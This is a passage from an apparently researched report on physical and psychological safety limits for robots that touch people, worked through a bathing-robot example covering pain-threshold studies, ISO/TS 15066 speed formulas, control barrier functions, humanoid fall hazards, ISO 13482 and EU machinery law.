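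|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 140 | 90 | 50 | 246 |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 | 63 | 37 | 149 |
| Forearm, over the bone | 160 | 108 | 51 | 315 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 | 162 | 87 | 261 |
| Palm, non-dominant hand | 140 | 165 | 84 | 395 |

At 28 of the 29 points, at least three-quarters of the Korean men began to feel pain at a force below the specification's limit. On the breastbone, the limit is nearly three times the third quartile of their pain thresholds. The German values are closer to the limits and exceed them at most points on the hand and lower leg. Age may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Park and colleagues tested 90 men aged 20 to 50 at 15 points and found that those under 30 had lower thresholds at every point, by up to a third.

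The force limits therefore do not mark the onset of pain for most healthy young men, although they may still prevent injury. The men in the Korean study bore much higher forces, and very few had even minor bruises. Han and colleagues suggest basing limits on maximum bearable pain so that robots can work faster. That might be acceptable for an occasional accident at work, but a bathing robot deliberately touches the same person day after day, so the force it applies should stay well below the most that person can bear.

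The pressure limits are also in dispute. Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz clamping test on a control group of 11 people. At the chewing muscle, the two teams measured almost the same median force, 15 N in Mainz and 14 N in Magdeburg, but very different median pressures, 66 and 26 N/cm². This suggests that the results differ because of how pressure was measured, not because of how sensitive the volunteers were. The pressure-measuring film did not cover the rounded corners of the probe, so both teams had to calculate the missing values.

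On the abdomen, the specification permits 140 N/cm², whereas three later studies found lower third quartiles: 91 for Park and colleagues, 40 for Behrens and Pliske, and 39 for Han and colleagues. Behrens and Pliske do not believe the Mainz pressures reflect people's real pain thresholds, and they recommend replacing them. The lower figures in all three studies give them a good case, but ISO kept the old limits in 2025.

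The impact tests cast doubt on the rule that people can tolerate twice as much force in a brief blow as in clamping. Behrens and Pliske found that people do tolerate more force in a blow, but for blunt contact the factor ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at a finger joint, and was only 1.2 on the breastbone. The measured impact limit for the breastbone is 110 N, but the specification permits 280 N.

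Part of the difference may come from whether the body part was free to move. The Magdeburg team strapped it in place, while *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes tests on 37 men aged 19 to 32 whose upper arms and thighs could move when a 13 kg pendulum struck them at up to 2 m/s. Their thresholds were higher than in Magdeburg but still below the specification's limits. The striking surfaces also had different shapes, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from the freedom to move. A man bracing his arm against the side of a bath is probably somewhere between the two conditions.

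Differences between people are larger than any of these differences between studies. In the Magdeburg impact tests, the thresholds for a blunt blow to the breastbone ranged from 15 to 240 N. Behrens and colleagues also found that men's and women's thresholds differ at some points on the body, and calculated their proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% male. Such limits describe a population, so a robot cannot use them to predict when a particular person will feel pain.

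### From a permitted force to a permitted speed

The specification converts each force limit into a maximum speed before contact. Measuring the force is not enough to keep a collision within the limit, because the sensors register the peak only after the robot has hit the person. The calculation treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them and needs five quantities.

- m_R is the effective mass of the robot, meaning the mass that the person feels at the point of contact.
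- m_H is the effective mass of the body part.
- *k* is the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre of compression.
- *v* is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other.
- *F* is the maximum permitted force.

Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation. The robot moves towards a body part at rest, and the flesh compresses until both are moving at the same speed. Momentum does not change during the collision, so this common speed is m_R × v / (m_R + m_H). The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact. The difference is ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

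μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

The missing energy has gone into compressing the flesh. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores F²/2k, so at the moment of greatest compression:

F²/2k = ½μv², and therefore v = F / √(μk)

This is the highest approach speed at which the force stays within the limit. The force peaks before the body part can bounce off, so any bounce makes no difference. The specification assumes a collision with no bounce, but Zanella and colleagues point out that the formula does not need this assumption. The formula does assume that flesh behaves like a simple spring. Real tissue stiffens as it compresses and absorbs energy, so Behrens and colleagues call the spring model a considerable simplification, though they still find it useful for estimating forces.

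Suppose the robot is reaching for a towel and its arm bumps the man's chest. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the specification's values for the chest as a force of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. Zanella and colleagues give an effective mass of 5.545 kg for the Franka Emika Panda, a light robot arm, with nothing in its gripper.

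- The reduced mass is μ = (5.545 × 40) / (5.545 + 40) = 4.87 kg.
- The stiffness is 25,000 N/m, so √(μk) = √(4.87 × 25,000) ≈ 349.
- For a brief impact the force limit doubles to 280 N, and v = 280 / 349 ≈ 0.80 m/s.
- With half that force, 140 N, v = 140 / 349 ≈ 0.40 m/s.

Halving the permitted force halves the permitted speed, because the masses and the stiffness stay the same. The energy that may go into the chest falls to a quarter, from about 1.6 joules to 0.4. Anyone who wants tighter limits for a particular group of people can use the formula to calculate how much slower the robot must move. With the 110 N that Behrens and Pliske measured for impacts on the breastbone, the arm could move at only 0.32 m/s, so the choice of pain study can reduce the same robot's permitted speed by more than half.

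### How heavy is the arm, and is the man trapped?

The formula looks exact, but engineers disagree about what to put into it. One dispute concerns the robot's effective mass. ISO/TS 15066 uses half the total mass of the moving parts, plus the load. This figure is the same in every position, whereas the mass a person feels depends on how the arm is bent and which way it is moving. An arm stretched out almost straight resists a push along its own length much more than a push from the side. The more exact formula is:

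1/m_R = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here *u* is the direction of contact, *M* is a matrix describing how the robot's mass resists movement at each joint, and *J* is a matrix relating joint movement to movement at the point of contact.

Zanella and colleagues compared the two methods for a Panda arm in positions across its whole workspace. For the chest, the simple rule cut the average permitted speed by 43%. It is usually more cautious, but in some positions it underestimates the mass and allows too high a speed. Even the simple rule can be hard to apply. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, studied four commercial robots and found reliable manufacturer's figures for joint masses for only one.

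The person's effective mass also depends on assumptions. A man's forearm has an anatomical mass of about 1.4 kg, but the specification uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm moves with it. For the thigh, it uses 75 kg instead of about 9.8 kg, on the grounds that a standing worker's leg cannot recoil. These values were not chosen for a man who has one leg in the bath and is leaning on a robot.

A bigger problem arises when a body part is trapped, because ISO/TS 15066 contains two conflicting pairs of definitions for transient and quasi-static contact, as Kirschner and colleagues show. The first pair depends only on whether the body part can recoil, while the second also depends on how long the contact lasts. Many robots now detect a collision and back away almost at once, so they can hit a trapped body part very briefly. That contact is quasi-static under the first pair, since the body part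 cannot recoil, but too short to be quasi-static under the second.

This happens in the bath if the man's forearm is resting on the rim and the gripper comes down on it. For the forearm, the specification gives a force limit of 160 N, a stiffness of 40 N/mm and an effective mass of 2 kg. With the Panda's effective mass, three ways of treating the contact give very different speeds.

| How the engineer treats the contact | Force limit | Reduced mass | Permitted speed |
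|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, with the arm free to recoil | 320 N | 1.47 kg | 1.32 m/s |
| Brief, with the arm unable to move | 320 N | 5.545 kg | 0.68 m/s |
| Clamping, with the arm unable to move | 160 N | 5.545 kg | 0.34 m/s |

When the arm cannot move, the calculation treats its mass as infinite, so the reduced mass equals the robot's mass. A manufacturer could defend using the first row by pointing to the wording about duration, even though the arm is trapped. Kirschner and colleagues think it most realistic to treat such a contact as both constrained and brief, which is closest to the second row. Zanella and colleagues recommend the third row whenever clamping is possible. For a frail man, the third row is the sensible choice because it would still protect him if the robot failed to back away.

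A robot that cannot detect which part of the body it might hit has to be programmed to assume it will hit the face. If trapping is also possible, Zanella and colleagues put the Panda's speed limit at about 0.10 m/s, an eighth of the speed in the chest example. Better cameras and sensors, if reliable, would therefore let a robot move faster within the same safety limits.

### How a controller keeps to a limit

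ISO/TS 15066 describes four ways for a robot to work near people. One stops the robot when a person comes close, and another lets it move only when a person guides it by hand. The other two, separation monitoring and force limiting, let it keep working by itself.

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot stays far enough away to stop before a person can reach it. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe systems that use laser scanners or overhead cameras to find people and slow the robot as they approach. The necessary distance depends on how far both the person and the robot travel before the robot stops. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm approaching at 0.5 m/s, and the arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. The person covers 0.64 m and the arm about 0.13 m, so the robot needs a separation of 0.77 m, plus a margin for sensor errors, to stop in time. This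 method works while the bathing robot is fetching a towel, but not during the lift, because the distance is then zero.

Power and force limiting allows contact. Before contact, the controller keeps the arm below the speed given by the formula. After contact, many factory robots stop or back away as soon as they detect an unexpected force. A bathing robot cannot simply copy this reaction, because backing away from a man halfway over the rim of the bath would drop him.

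A gentler method is impedance control, which makes the arm behave as though a spring and a damper connected it to its intended position, so it gives way when somebody pushes it. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use this method to make the arm behave as if it were lighter, which raises the permitted speed. Another approach gives the controller a limited energy budget, called an energy tank. Any energy the controller adds to the movement comes out of the tank, and when the tank is empty, the controller can add no more. Zanella and colleagues warn that if the designer sets the budget too high, the system can be formally proven stable but still provide very little protection. The robot could also release the permitted energy in one sudden jerk, so they recommend limiting power as well.

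Control barrier functions offer a more general method. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the robot's state *x*, which includes positions and speeds, so that *h* is zero or more whenever the state is acceptable. All the states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. The controller must then satisfy a condition at every moment:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a positive number the designer picks. The value of *h* may fall quickly while it is large, only slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it reaches zero. If *h* starts at h₀, it is at least h₀e^(−αt) after *t* seconds. This bound shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

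For a speed limit of 0.40 m/s, the designer can use *h* = 0.40 − *v*. Since *h* falls as fast as *v* rises, the condition limits acceleration to α × (0.40 − *v*). With α set to 2 per second, the arm's maximum acceleration is 0.6 m/s² when it is moving at 0.10 m/s, 0.2 m/s² at 0.30 m/s, and zero at 0.40 m/s.

Engineers usually build this condition into a safety filter, a layer of software between the motion planner and the motors. The filter checks each command against the condition and replaces any that fails with the closest command that passes. The condition is a behavioural constraint in the strict sense because it does not include the value of the task.

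The proof holds only if the sensors measure the state correctly, the model correctly predicts how the robot will respond, and the motors are strong enough to carry out a command that passes. The man can also break the limit himself by lurching forward, because the formula uses the speed at which he and the arm approach each other. That speed may jump above the limit before any motor can react.

### What the guarantee leaves out

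The guarantee covers only what *h* measures. If *h* measures the gripper's speed, it stays positive even when the gripper opens and drops the man. The designer can add a second function that requires a minimum grip force while his feet are off the floor, alongside a maximum that protects his skin. But wet skin is slippery, so holding him may take more force than the maximum allows. The two safe sets then share no state and no command can satisfy both limits, so the designer again needs a fallback for emergencies.

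Collision limits are also a poor guide to the lift itself. Zanella and colleagues note that standards contain little about sustained contact, which can strain muscles and joints without any impact. A 70 kg man presses on a chair with nearly 690 N, more than three times the largest force in the specification's table, and feels no pain because the seat spreads his weight. The blunt probe in the Magdeburg tests was only 30 mm across. A robot that supports a man's whole body needs limits for wide, padded surfaces that hold him for half a minute, which these experiments did not measure.

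Some harms involve no dangerous force. After the bath, the robot hands the man the wrong pill, his wife's heart medicine. Its arm moves at 0.10 m/s and its fingers barely touch his palm, well within every limit on speed, force and pressure. The robot's joints, motors and force sensors are in the same state as they would be with the right pill, so nothing calculated from that state alone can reveal the error.

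A designer could define *h* as 1 for the right pill and −1 for the wrong one. But this function jumps from 1 to −1 instead of falling gradually, so a condition on its rate of change can't guide the motors. To compute *h*, the robot would also have to recognise the pill and know what the man's doctor had prescribed.

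## Why do robots that touch people need tighter limits than other machines?

The factory limits on force and pressure do not cover a robot that bathes someone. ISO (2025) excludes "handling or lifting or transporting people" from ISO 10218-1, the part of its industrial standard on the robot itself. It also excludes places open to "the public, all ages or non-working adults". A robot that lifts a retired man at home falls outside the standard under both exclusions.

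The exclusions make sense because factories protect people mainly with methods that a bathing robot cannot use. Cars are also a useful comparison because they injure far more people than robots do, yet most societies accept them.

| | Fenced industrial arm | Factory robot beside workers | Car | Robot helping a man out of the bath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with people | The fence prevents it | Occasional, mostly accidental | A crash | The task itself |
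| Who is at risk | Workers | Workers | Anyone on or near the road | Frail people, children, visitors |
| Training | Yes | Yes | The driver only | None |
| Surroundings | A fixed cell | A planned workspace | Roads with signs and rules | Any bathroom |
| Can the person get away? | They are already outside | Usually | Sometimes | Often not |
| What happens when the power goes | The arm halts | The arm halts | The car rolls to a stop | The man or the robot may fall |

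On 25 January 1979 a robot killed a worker at a Ford factory in Michigan, where robots picked parts from shelves. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes how factories responded to early deaths with fences and interlocks, which stop a robot when somebody opens the gate, and how some workers bypassed them. A fence hardly interferes with a factory's work, because nobody needs to be within reach of a welding arm while it welds. Cars also depend on distance, and pedestrians mostly keep to the pavement. The people inside are protected by seat belts and crash-tested seats, and the driver has a licence.

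### Contact every day

When a robot's task is to touch people, small risks add up quickly because contact is frequent. Suppose a factory robot bumps a worker twice a year and each bump has a 1% chance of breaking the skin, so the worker's yearly risk is about 2%. If a robot lifts a man out of the bath every day with the same 1% risk per lift, it has a 97% chance of tearing his skin at least once in the year and will do so three or four times on average. To bring his yearly risk down to 2%, the maker would have to cut the risk of each lift to about 1 in 18,000.

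This argument for tighter limits holds even if the man is as robust as the worker. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) make a similar calculation for reliability in *What "Safe Robot" Means*. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most mistakes with a towel are harmless, but a robot that handles people makes many of its movements while holding somebody, when a mistake could injure them.

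### Frail people and children

The man is frailer than the worker. The volunteers in the pain studies were healthy adults, nearly all of working age, whereas the service-robot standard ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots for users "irrespective of age or capability".

*Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) describes collisions between a service robot and crash-test dummies of an adult and a child. At 3.1 m/s, about 11 km/h, a child would have an estimated 50% risk of serious chest injury, 20% of serious neck injury and 14% of serious head injury. For an adult, the main danger from the impact was a broken shin, at 33%. Both could also suffer severe head injuries when they hit the ground. Keeping the impact speed below 1.5 m/s, or covering the robot in absorbent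 material, brought the risk of impact injuries below 5%.

The same robot at the same speed could therefore injure an adult's leg or a child's chest, probably because they are at about the same height. A limit chosen for shins cannot protect the child. Neither dummy represented a frail 80-year-old, and a bathing robot should never move at 3.1 m/s, so the figures do not apply directly to the bathroom. The result about secondary falls is more relevant there, because a nudge too gentle to bruise the man could still knock him over and injure him in the fall.

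ISO recognises part of this problem in its 2024 draft revision of ISO 13482. In a footnote, it tells makers to consider whether the data in two other standards are relevant to the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". These are ISO 13855, on how fast people approach a machine, and ISO 15534, on ergonomic design. An old man with a walking frame approaches more slowly than the figure in ISO 13855, and a running child may approach faster. But the footnote applies only to those two standards, so it is not a warning about force limits.

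### No training and no way out

A factory can train its workers to keep their hands away from a particular joint and discipline those who don't. People in a home have had no such training. A grandchild may climb on the robot, and a neighbour who has come to help may not know that it is about to turn.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that elderly residents, children, pets, clutter and tight spaces are the normal conditions of a home, not edge cases. A maker could restrict a robot to standard rooms and healthy adults, but Lee thinks such a machine would hardly count as a domestic robot.

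The man's inability to move away matters even more. A worker who sees a slow arm coming can step aside, and can pull back if it touches him. The man in the bath is wet and off balance, and the robot is holding him. The contents list of the 2024 draft includes, under control systems, separate clauses on the severity of an injury, its probability, and the possibility of avoiding it. Makers use such estimates to decide how reliable a safety function must be. A man whom the robot is holding over the rim has almost no chance of avoiding injury, so the robot needs a more reliable control system than an arm beside a worker would need for the same fault.

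The ISO draft also defines a "low-power wearable robot" as one that a user can overpower, so whether a robot belongs to this class depends on the user's strength. An assistive suit, for example, might belong when a 40-year-old wears it but not when an 80-year-old does.

### When stopping is the hazard

Engineers traditionally make a machine safe in an emergency by using a pair of electrical switches, called contactors, to cut power to its motors so that it stops. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite a reference design from Siemens, their employer, in which this part of the system has about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours.

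A conventional machine stays safe when its power is cut, but an actively balanced robot, such as a two-legged humanoid, falls over. Its safe state is standing still, which requires working sensors, software and motors. Ding and colleagues call this difference the fail-passive gap. The maker of a conventional machine can use the failure rate of the contactors that cut its power, but the maker of a balancing robot has no established failure rate for the software that keeps it upright.

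Braking a walking robot harder does not necessarily help, because an abrupt halt can tip it over. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly, but in the middle of a step it usually has to put its foot down first. Ding and colleagues tested a Unitree G1 humanoid in a cell of 3 m by 1.5 m, with a light curtain across the side that people could enter. The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, and delays in the electronics brought the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed specified in ISO 13855, covers 1.76 m, more than the shorter side of the cell. The standard then adds an allowance for how far somebody can reach through the curtain before it detects them, so the required gap would take up much of a small bathroom.

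Ding and colleagues also cut the robot's communication link in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time and never fell. Twelve trials without a fall are encouraging, but they are statistically compatible with a fall rate of up to about one in five.

A falling robot could seriously hurt anyone underneath. If a 35 kg humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.6 m, the fall releases about 206 joules. The worked example based on the factory limits allowed about 1.6 joules into a man's chest. Only part of the fall's energy would reach the person, but even a tenth of it would be about thirteen times the amount allowed in that example.

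A heavy wheeled base like E-BAR's keeps the robot from toppling, but the man can still fall. If the power fails while he is over the rim, limp arms would drop him. Brakes that lock the arms would hold him, but someone would then have to get him down. A close-contact service robot with any base is therefore in a safe state only when the person is safe too.

ISO is writing a separate standard for actively balanced robots, ISO 25785-1, but it covers only industrial use. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade body A3, said at a conference covered in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and aimed to publish in about May 2028. She also singled out falls after a loss of power as a new hazard that the standard has to address.

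ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which has reached the committee draft stage, covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A note in its scope refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. A humanoid that bathes people would therefore come under that general service-robot standard, even though ISO's specialist group on falling robots is writing the industrial one. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 does have clauses on mechanical stability and power failure.

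### Incidents and a lawsuit

Public evidence about injuries from humanoids is thin, partly because few people have lived or worked near one. Rachman and colleagues report that makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and that forecasters expect around 82,000 in 2026. Some of the best-known incidents were recorded on video. In one from May 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid hanging from a stand suddenly thrashes its arms and legs with people close by. Such a video shows that violent, unplanned movement can happen, but nobody can calculate from it how often it does.

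In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company. He alleged that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction, and that Figure had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods.

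Part of that dispute is about how hard the robot can hit, which an independent laboratory could measure. But the laboratory needs a limit to judge whether the force is too high, and the service-robot standard has never supplied a full set of limits.

### What ISO 13482 leaves to the maker

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. The bath example fits the standard well, since *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, from the British national standards body BSI, lists help with getting into and out of a bath or shower among the tasks. The standard does not apply to medical devices, so the maker's stated purpose for a robot affects which rules it has to follow.

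ISO warns in its summary of the 2014 edition that, when it published the standard, there were no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on impacts, such as pain or injury limits. The factory limits came out two years later. ISO reviewed the 2014 edition in 2020 and confirmed it.

In the 2024 draft, two definitions show how much the maker still has to decide. ISO defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot "that is permitted by the manufacturer". A "hazardous force" is a force from some point on the robot that "creates an unacceptable risk". Neither definition contains a number. To apply them to the bath, a maker has to work through several decisions:

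- which parts of the man's body the robot may touch, for example his back and forearms but not his neck
- which users to plan for, since an 80-year-old with thin skin and a fit 60-year-old with a bad knee need different limits
- what chance of torn skin or a broken rib is acceptable for those users
- what force on each part of the body keeps the risk below that level
- how to test that the robot stays within the force.

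ISO's technical report ISO/TR 23482-1 describes test methods for personal care robots. BSI explains, however, that the manufacturer chooses the tests and their parameters from its own risk assessment, which may justify tests that are not in the report. One manufacturer could cap the grip on a forearm at 51 N, using the Korean data on when pain begins, while another could use the factory limit of 160 N, and both could cite a respectable source.

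ISO has a reasonable case for this approach. The draft covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots, and a single table of forces would probably be too strict for some and too lax for others. A risk assessment can also account for a particular user's condition, which a table cannot. But the quality of the assessment depends on a company that has a commercial interest in finding the risk acceptable.

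The revision also narrows the standard's scope. The 2014 edition includes domestic animals and property where appropriate, so it would have given the man's dog some protection, while the draft is "limited primarily to human safety".

ISO does not appear to have published the revision yet. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a final draft in the approval phase and the 2014 edition as current. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar page from the testing company Intertek, already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026", but that may only anticipate the publication date, and ISO's own listing is better evidence.

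### Does the revision miss the main problem?

Lee's main complaint is that a robot and a person continually change each other's behaviour, yet no current standard sets enforceable rules for this in the home. He says ISO 13482 acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable movement and wrong autonomous decisions, but lacks binding criteria, test methods and means of enforcement for hazards that arise from the interaction between person and machine.

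This would be too strong as a criticism of the whole draft. ISO makes an annex on the performance of safety functions normative, so a maker that claims to meet the standard has to follow it. Most of the hazards also have their own clause on verification and validation. The narrower claim is persuasive. Suppose the man stiffens because the grip startles him, the robot tightens its grip because he feels less secure, and he stiffens further. A test with a limp dummy would not reveal this cycle, because a dummy does not react.

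Lee also asks whose body and behaviour a committee treats as normal. Somebody has to choose the gait, reaction time and risk tolerance that makers design for, and Lee wants the committee to make that choice openly. He argues that the working groups do not systematically include older adults, who are often the intended users. Engineers cannot deduce from force data whether the man in the bath would accept more bruises in return for a bath whenever he likes.

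Research may not fill the gap soon. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concerned physical safety, with less attention to standards and to social and ethical questions. Sárosi also found that the use of key safety standards in research lagged behind the technology.

### The law in the European Union

Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive as the main law for machines. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, says it will apply from 20 January 2027. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transition period in which makers can choose between the two laws. The law a robot must meet therefore depends on when its maker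 places it on the market.

Like the directive, the regulation sets general requirements and leaves most of the numbers to standards. The draft of ISO 13482 has annexes that relate its clauses to the requirements of both laws. So if the standard has no force limit for frail skin, a maker cannot look one up in the law.

The regulation's ergonomic principles, which Certifico reproduces, require designers to allow for "the variability of the operator's physical dimensions, strength and stamina". This could support limits that depend on the person. But the requirement covers only the operator, and a man being lifted out of the bath by a robot may not count as one.

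The rules for AI in machines are also unsettled. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the EU's AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a critical commentary, explains that the amendment removed machinery and its AI safety components from the act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, a bathing robot whose AI model controls when it lets go of somebody will have to meet the general requirements for machinery, but no equivalent requirements written for AI.

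### When a tight limit drops the man

Tighter limits can also injure people. If the man slips, the robot has to stop his fall, and this takes much more force than the factory limits allow.

Suppose he weighs 70 kg and drops 10 cm before the robot's arms take his weight. The arms then bring him to rest over a distance *d*. All the energy he loses in falling has to go into the arms, so the average force is:

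F = m × g × (h + d) / d

Here *m* is his mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and *h* is the distance he drops before the arms take his weight. If the arms stop him over another 10 cm, the average force is about 1,370 N. If they give way gradually over 30 cm, the average force is about 920 N, but he needs 30 cm of clear space beneath him. The largest force in the factory specification is 220 N, for the thigh, or 440 N in a brief impact, so such a cap would rule out any ordinary catch with a single contact.

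A cap on total force could forbid a catch that leaves hardly a mark, because padded arms spread the force over a large area. If they spread 1,370 N over 600 cm² of a person's back and sides, the average pressure is about 2.3 N/cm². The lowest pain threshold measured on the abdomen was 39 N/cm². The comparison is rough, because that threshold was measured with a small probe and a wide squeeze can break a brittle rib without hurting the skin.

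For an ordinary lift, the right cap on grip force depends on how likely and how severe each kind of injury is. In the earlier example, being unhurt had a utility of 1, torn skin 0.8 and a broken hip 0.2. If a tight cap leads to torn skin in 1% of lifts and a fall with a broken hip in another 1%, the expected loss of utility is 0.010 per lift. If a looser cap leads to torn skin in 3% and a broken hip in 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.0068, so the looser cap is better for him.

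If the robot and the two caps stay the same but the man's skin heals so badly that a tear lowers his utility to 0.5, the expected loss becomes 0.013 with the tight cap and 0.0158 with the loose one. The tight cap is now better.

### Limits that depend on the task and the person

The numbers above support setting different limits for different kinds of contact. While the robot is reaching past the man for a towel, any contact is an accident with no benefit to him, so the limits on speed and force can be very low. During a planned lift, the robot needs to hold him firmly, so the limits should be on pressure, rubbing and how long it holds him. During a catch, the robot should be free to use a large total force for a second or so, provided it spreads the force over wide pads and keeps away from his neck.

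The limits for each task should vary with the person. A nurse or doctor could enter that someone bruises easily or has brittle bones. A robot that does not recognise the person should use the settings for the frailest likely user, at least until the person actually falls and it has to act.

However, a robot with several limits can apply the wrong one. Suppose the man being lifted slips in 1 lift out of 200, and the robot detects 99% of slips but raises a false alarm in 1% of normal lifts. About two thirds of its catches will happen when he is not falling. The catch therefore has to be safe for a man who is just sitting back down, which is another reason to use wide, soft contact instead of a hard grip.

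Limits that vary by task and frailty are also harder to test. A laboratory can check a single limit by pressing a gauge against the gripper. Three tasks and four levels of frailty give twelve combinations to test, as well as every switch between them, and the maker has to show that the robot cannot stay in its catching mode once the man is safe. A maker could also escape the tighter limits by classifying rough lifts as catches, so the standard would need to define a catch by something an inspector can check afterwards, such as how fast the man was dropping when the robot tightened its grip.

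## Should the rule cover harm that leaves no injury?

A robot could stay within every force limit and still frighten, embarrass, lie to or film a man it is bathing. Under ISO's definition, these count as harm only if they damage his health, for example if months of being startled when the robot lifts him cause an anxiety disorder. Many philosophical accounts of harm are broader.

The main harms a wider rule might cover are fear and stress, humiliation, deception, emotional dependence, loss of privacy, and unequal treatment. A robot can detect some of these by checking its own conduct, but to detect others it would have to know what the person feels.

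### What the standards count

BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, defines ethical harm very broadly, as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being" (first edition, 2016, quoted in Winfield and Winkle, 2020, *RoboTed*). The standard defines ethical hazards and ethical risks on the same pattern as ISO 12100, so engineers can include them in the kind of risk assessment they already know how to do.

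The current edition dates from 2023. BSI (2023) lists changes to one table and two clauses, meant to help users identify ethical risks. The other changes are editorial corrections, so the definition probably hasn't changed. BSI counts psychological and social hazards as ethical ones, and treats physical safety as part of ethical design. StandICT.eu's *Robots and robotic devices*, in its summary of the earlier edition, gives one reason, which is that most physical hazards also cause fear and stress. If the robot nearly drops the man, he may be uninjured but still dread his next bath.

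However, defining harm as "anything likely to compromise" well-being sets no minimum severity. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) also points out that BS 8611 is guidance and not a code of practice. It advises makers but sets no criteria that a robot must pass.

ISO's draft revision of the service-robot standard is narrower in scope, but it does set requirements. It has a clause headed "Mental stress", about a page long, next to one on physical stress and posture. Both are among the general safety requirements, which are meant to eliminate the risk from each hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. A maker therefore has to treat mental stress as a hazard, as it would a hot surface or an unstable base.

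*Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of public views on wellbeing robots, found that the 2014 ISO standard does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. That is slightly too harsh, because the standard includes a clause on "stress, posture and usage" (ISO, 2014). But stress is only part of the problem, since a person who happily believes a robot's lies is not stressed by them.

### Fear, stress and humiliation

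A robot could look for fear in the man's heart rate, voice, muscle tension or face. All of these are poor evidence in a bathroom, because hot water and the effort of standing up raise the heart rate, and a grimace may come from a stiff knee. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) states that most industrial robots already have protective stops or similar safeguards, but that psychological safety requires additional sensing of people and their context.

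Some makers say they have solved the sensing problem, but accuracy figures for emotion recognition usually measure how often software agrees with labels that observers have given to faces, not how well it detects what somebody feels. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer of humanoids, sells a companion robot whose AI model recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) warns that scientists dispute the practice of matching expressions to emotions, and cites research in which people responded differently to the same expression.

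Asking the man is easier and often better. It fails if he has dementia, or if he is too polite or too dependent on the robot to complain.

Humiliation is harder still, because it depends on what an event means to him. He may not mind being naked in front of a nurse but find it unbearable with his daughter in the doorway. No sensor detects that difference in his body, but a robot can detect some of the circumstances, such as whether the door is open, who else is in the room and whether a towel covers him.

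### Deception and emotional dependence

Outright lies are the easiest psychological wrongs to detect because a robot can check some of its statements, such as a claim that the camera is off, against its own records. But even a ban on lying has hard cases. If a man with dementia asks every evening when his dead wife is coming home, the true answer may cause him new grief each time.

False impressions are much harder to detect. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) reports a workshop on Ari, a humanoid assistive robot, in which participants asked how each function might differ from what a user expects. They noted that users might reasonably assume Ari's cameras are behind its "eyes", or that its humanlike arms can lift more than they can. A user who leans on those arms could get hurt, even though nobody has told him anything false. The five participants also wrote the paper, so the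 workshop shows what misunderstandings experts can imagine but did not test how users react.

A robot could look for emotional dependence by counting hours of conversation or noticing that its user phones his family less often. But a man who uses a bathing robot every day is using it as intended, and he may talk to it because nobody else visits. Winfield and Winkle found no agreed measures for psychological hazards such as excessive trust, and they expect the risk to vary between cultures.

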